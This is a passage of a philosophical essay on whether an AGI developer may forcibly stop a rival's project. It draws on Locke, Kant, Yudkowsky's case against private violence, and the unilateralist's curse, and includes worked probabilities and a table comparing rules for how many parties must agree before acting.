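Locke's right cannot justify the plan. A permanent ban on AGI projects covers people who have not started one and have done no wrong, so it is a new law, not a penalty for an offence, and Locke held that nobody in a state of nature may make laws for others. Kant would let the developer force others into a common legal order, but only if its laws also bound the developer. A project that closes all its rivals and continues its own work has exempted itself from the law it imposes.

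A developer can reason in a similar way without attacking anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes "benevolent preemption", in which a developer believes its rivals' safety measures are worse than its own and concludes that the world will be safer if it builds AGI first. Besides the profit from winning, the developer also sees a "saviour premium", the benefit of keeping a less careful rival from winning. The paper attributes this reasoning to the leaders of major AI laboratories.

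The law of nature does not forbid a developer from building something first, if the thing is safe. But developers A and B can both reason this way, and each will then speed up because it thinks the other is dangerous. At most one of them can be right that it is the safer developer, and the race makes both less safe.

### Force that people can foresee

Yudkowsky (2026) argued against private violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay published in April 2026 after someone threw a firebomb at the house of OpenAI's Sam Altman. He still held that AI much more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone, and he wanted an international ban on building it. Under the ban, the specialised chips that train large AI systems would be kept in a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

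He admitted that such a ban rests on force. If a country defied it and diplomacy failed, he thought other states should be willing to destroy the offending data centre with conventional weapons. But he distinguished state force from private violence by whether people can predict and avoid it. In a well-run state, force comes from a few known sources, and people can avoid it by learning the rules. Someone who pays his taxes knows that nobody will come for him. With private violence, people cannot know who might attack them or why. He wanted Altman to have only the force of the law to fear, and to be able to avoid even that.

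He also argued that private violence would not work. A ban on dangerous AI has to apply everywhere, because a system in one country can kill people in another. No executive, researcher or company is indispensable, so if one stopped, the rest would carry on with the same chips. Closing 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also calls for worldwide enforcement because the danger is worldwide. It adds that limiting computing power alone would not be enough, because better algorithms could still make AI more capable.

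If this is correct, A's plan fails Locke's test of restraint, because harming B would only move its engineers to another firm and would protect nobody.

One reader objected that closing a leading laboratory might gain months, which governments could use to pass laws. Another replied that this depends on the method, because political violence makes it harder to build the coalition that a worldwide agreement needs. Yudkowsky also argued, citing statistics, that non-violent movements succeed more often, and readers disagreed about how good the statistics are. One who had reviewed the research thought it about 80 per cent likely that violent protest does not work and 90 per cent likely that peaceful protest does, but granted that little of the research covers movements that mix the two.

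A more serious problem is that an argument from futility seems to permit violence that would succeed. One reader said Yudkowsky had rejected this inference elsewhere, and cited his older essay on why good ends do not justify bad means among human beings. The problem matters for A because a developer with AI far ahead of everyone else's might succeed where a man with a firebomb could not. The argument about predictable force works better against such a developer. B could not look up A's rules in advance or appeal against A's verdict. Even if A published its rules, firm C might publish different ones, and B could obey A's rules and still break C's.

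Another reader who replied to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* accepted that predictable enforcement is better than vigilantism, but denied that only states can provide it. The reader argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the king was violating, not because it was already part of the state. A reader in Russia wrote from experience that some governments write their laws so that everybody breaks them, and then nobody can avoid punishment by obeying.

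Both readers are right that a state can be as arbitrary as a bandit, and Locke said the same about absolute kings. But Parliament is a poor precedent for A, because Parliament claimed to speak for the country, even though few people could vote for it, while A speaks for its shareholders. When a government betrays its trust, Locke returns power to the people as a body, and having the best evidence would not entitle a company to that power.

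Someone else asked what should happen when legislators refuse to act, since large technology companies have the money to block any effective measure. The practical answer was that anyone who tried to stop AI by force would face the armed forces of the United States, China and every other country that protects its own developers, and that winning a vote is much easier. There is also an answer of principle. Legislators who have looked at A's evidence and honestly doubt it have made a decision, even if it is a bad one. If lobbyists have corrupted them, the remedy is to replace them. A is also a technology company with lobbyists, so anyone who distrusts the industry's influence has the same reason to distrust A.

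### When many people may act

Even if A has no wish to profit, has studied the evidence carefully and would stop at once if proved wrong, there is still a reason to doubt its decision. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and goes ahead. When any member of a group can act for everyone, the most enthusiastic member decides for the group, and that member is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

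The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful action to become more likely as more parties are able to take it alone. If each of *N* parties has an independent chance *p* of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose that B's project is safe, that ten firms and governments could each stop it, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it must. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one wrongly stops B. With twenty parties, that chance rises to about 64 per cent.

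Nobody in this example is selfish or biased, and each party is right nineteen times out of twenty. The curse is therefore a different problem from the partiality that worried Locke, and Martha's fairness does not solve it. The curse is awkward for a right that everyone holds, because each additional holder makes it more likely that someone will punish an innocent person. To bring the ten parties' combined risk down to 5 per cent, each could be wrong only about once in two hundred cases.

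Bostrom and colleagues extend the point to cases in which any one party can spoil something good, as A would if it stopped a safe project. They also note that even a reversible action can start a wasteful tug-of-war. If C thinks that A has wronged B, C may undo A's work or act against A itself.

A follower of Locke can reply that giving the right to everyone also makes it less likely that a real offender escapes. That is true, but the question is how much it increases the risk of wrongful punishment. Suppose each of the ten has a 60 per cent chance (again an invented number) of recognising a truly dangerous project. The table compares three rules for how many must agree before anyone acts.

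| Who must agree | Chance of stopping a safe project | Chance of failing to stop a dangerous one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of the ten | 40% | 1 in 10,000 |
| At least three | about 1% | about 1% |
| At least six | about 3 in a million | 37% |

Locke's rule almost never misses a real danger, but it stops two in five safe projects. Requiring a majority almost eliminates wrongful closures but lets through more than a third of the dangerous projects. Requiring A to convince two others first does well on both counts. The best number of parties to convince would change if one mistake were much worse than the other, and someone who thinks that a missed danger means extinction may accept many wrongful closures. But it would be odd for A to act without convincing anybody, because if nine parties have seen the same evidence and are not alarmed, A is more likely to be wrong than they are.

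The figures hold only if the ten make their mistakes independently. Real AI companies read the same research and hire from the same universities, so they will often be wrong together. This lowers the 40 per cent figure, but it also makes agreement among three of them less reassuring.

The curse also applies to B. If ten developers each decide for themselves whether a new kind of system is safe enough to build, the most optimistic one will build it, and B may be that developer. So A could be the most fearful developer and B the most confident, and neither can tell from its own estimate alone.

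Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should act alone less often, by whatever method fits the case. They might share their evidence, or consider what it would mean if their estimate turned out to be the most extreme. They might also keep their own opinion but defer to the group when they act, by obeying existing laws or holding a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could settle the safety questions together. The pause held until they agreed on guidelines the following year. Obeying existing laws works less well across borders, because if every firm obeys its own government, the most permissive government decides for the world.

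*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* answers that history is full of people who were right to act alone, such as Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands when his colleagues thought it pointless. It argues that people already feel strong pressure to conform, and that a principle adding to that pressure would slow progress. Bostrom and his co-authors had conceded much of this, and mentioned Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War.

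These cases do not help A much. Semmelweis and Ellsberg gave people information and let them decide what to do, and A could do the same with its evidence. Tubman did defy the law and her opponents, but she was freeing people held by force, and she knew they were suffering without having to estimate a probability. One reader of the essay suggested that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would leave A free to publish whatever it believes about B.

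Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) adds that institutions usually keep the curse under control. A chemist with a promising drug need not worry much about being over-optimistic, because years of trials will catch the mistake. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and gave future AI as an example of all three. A developer therefore has the most reason to doubt its own judgment in the same situations where it can most plausibly complain that no authority is doing its job.

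A vote among the ten would be an improvement, but it would leave out nearly everyone affected by the result. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which two of the three parties able to act favour acting, while almost all of the millions who would be affected oppose it. They suggest that it might be morally better to include the millions in the vote. Despite their faults, governments are the only bodies in this dispute that can claim to have consulted the people affected.
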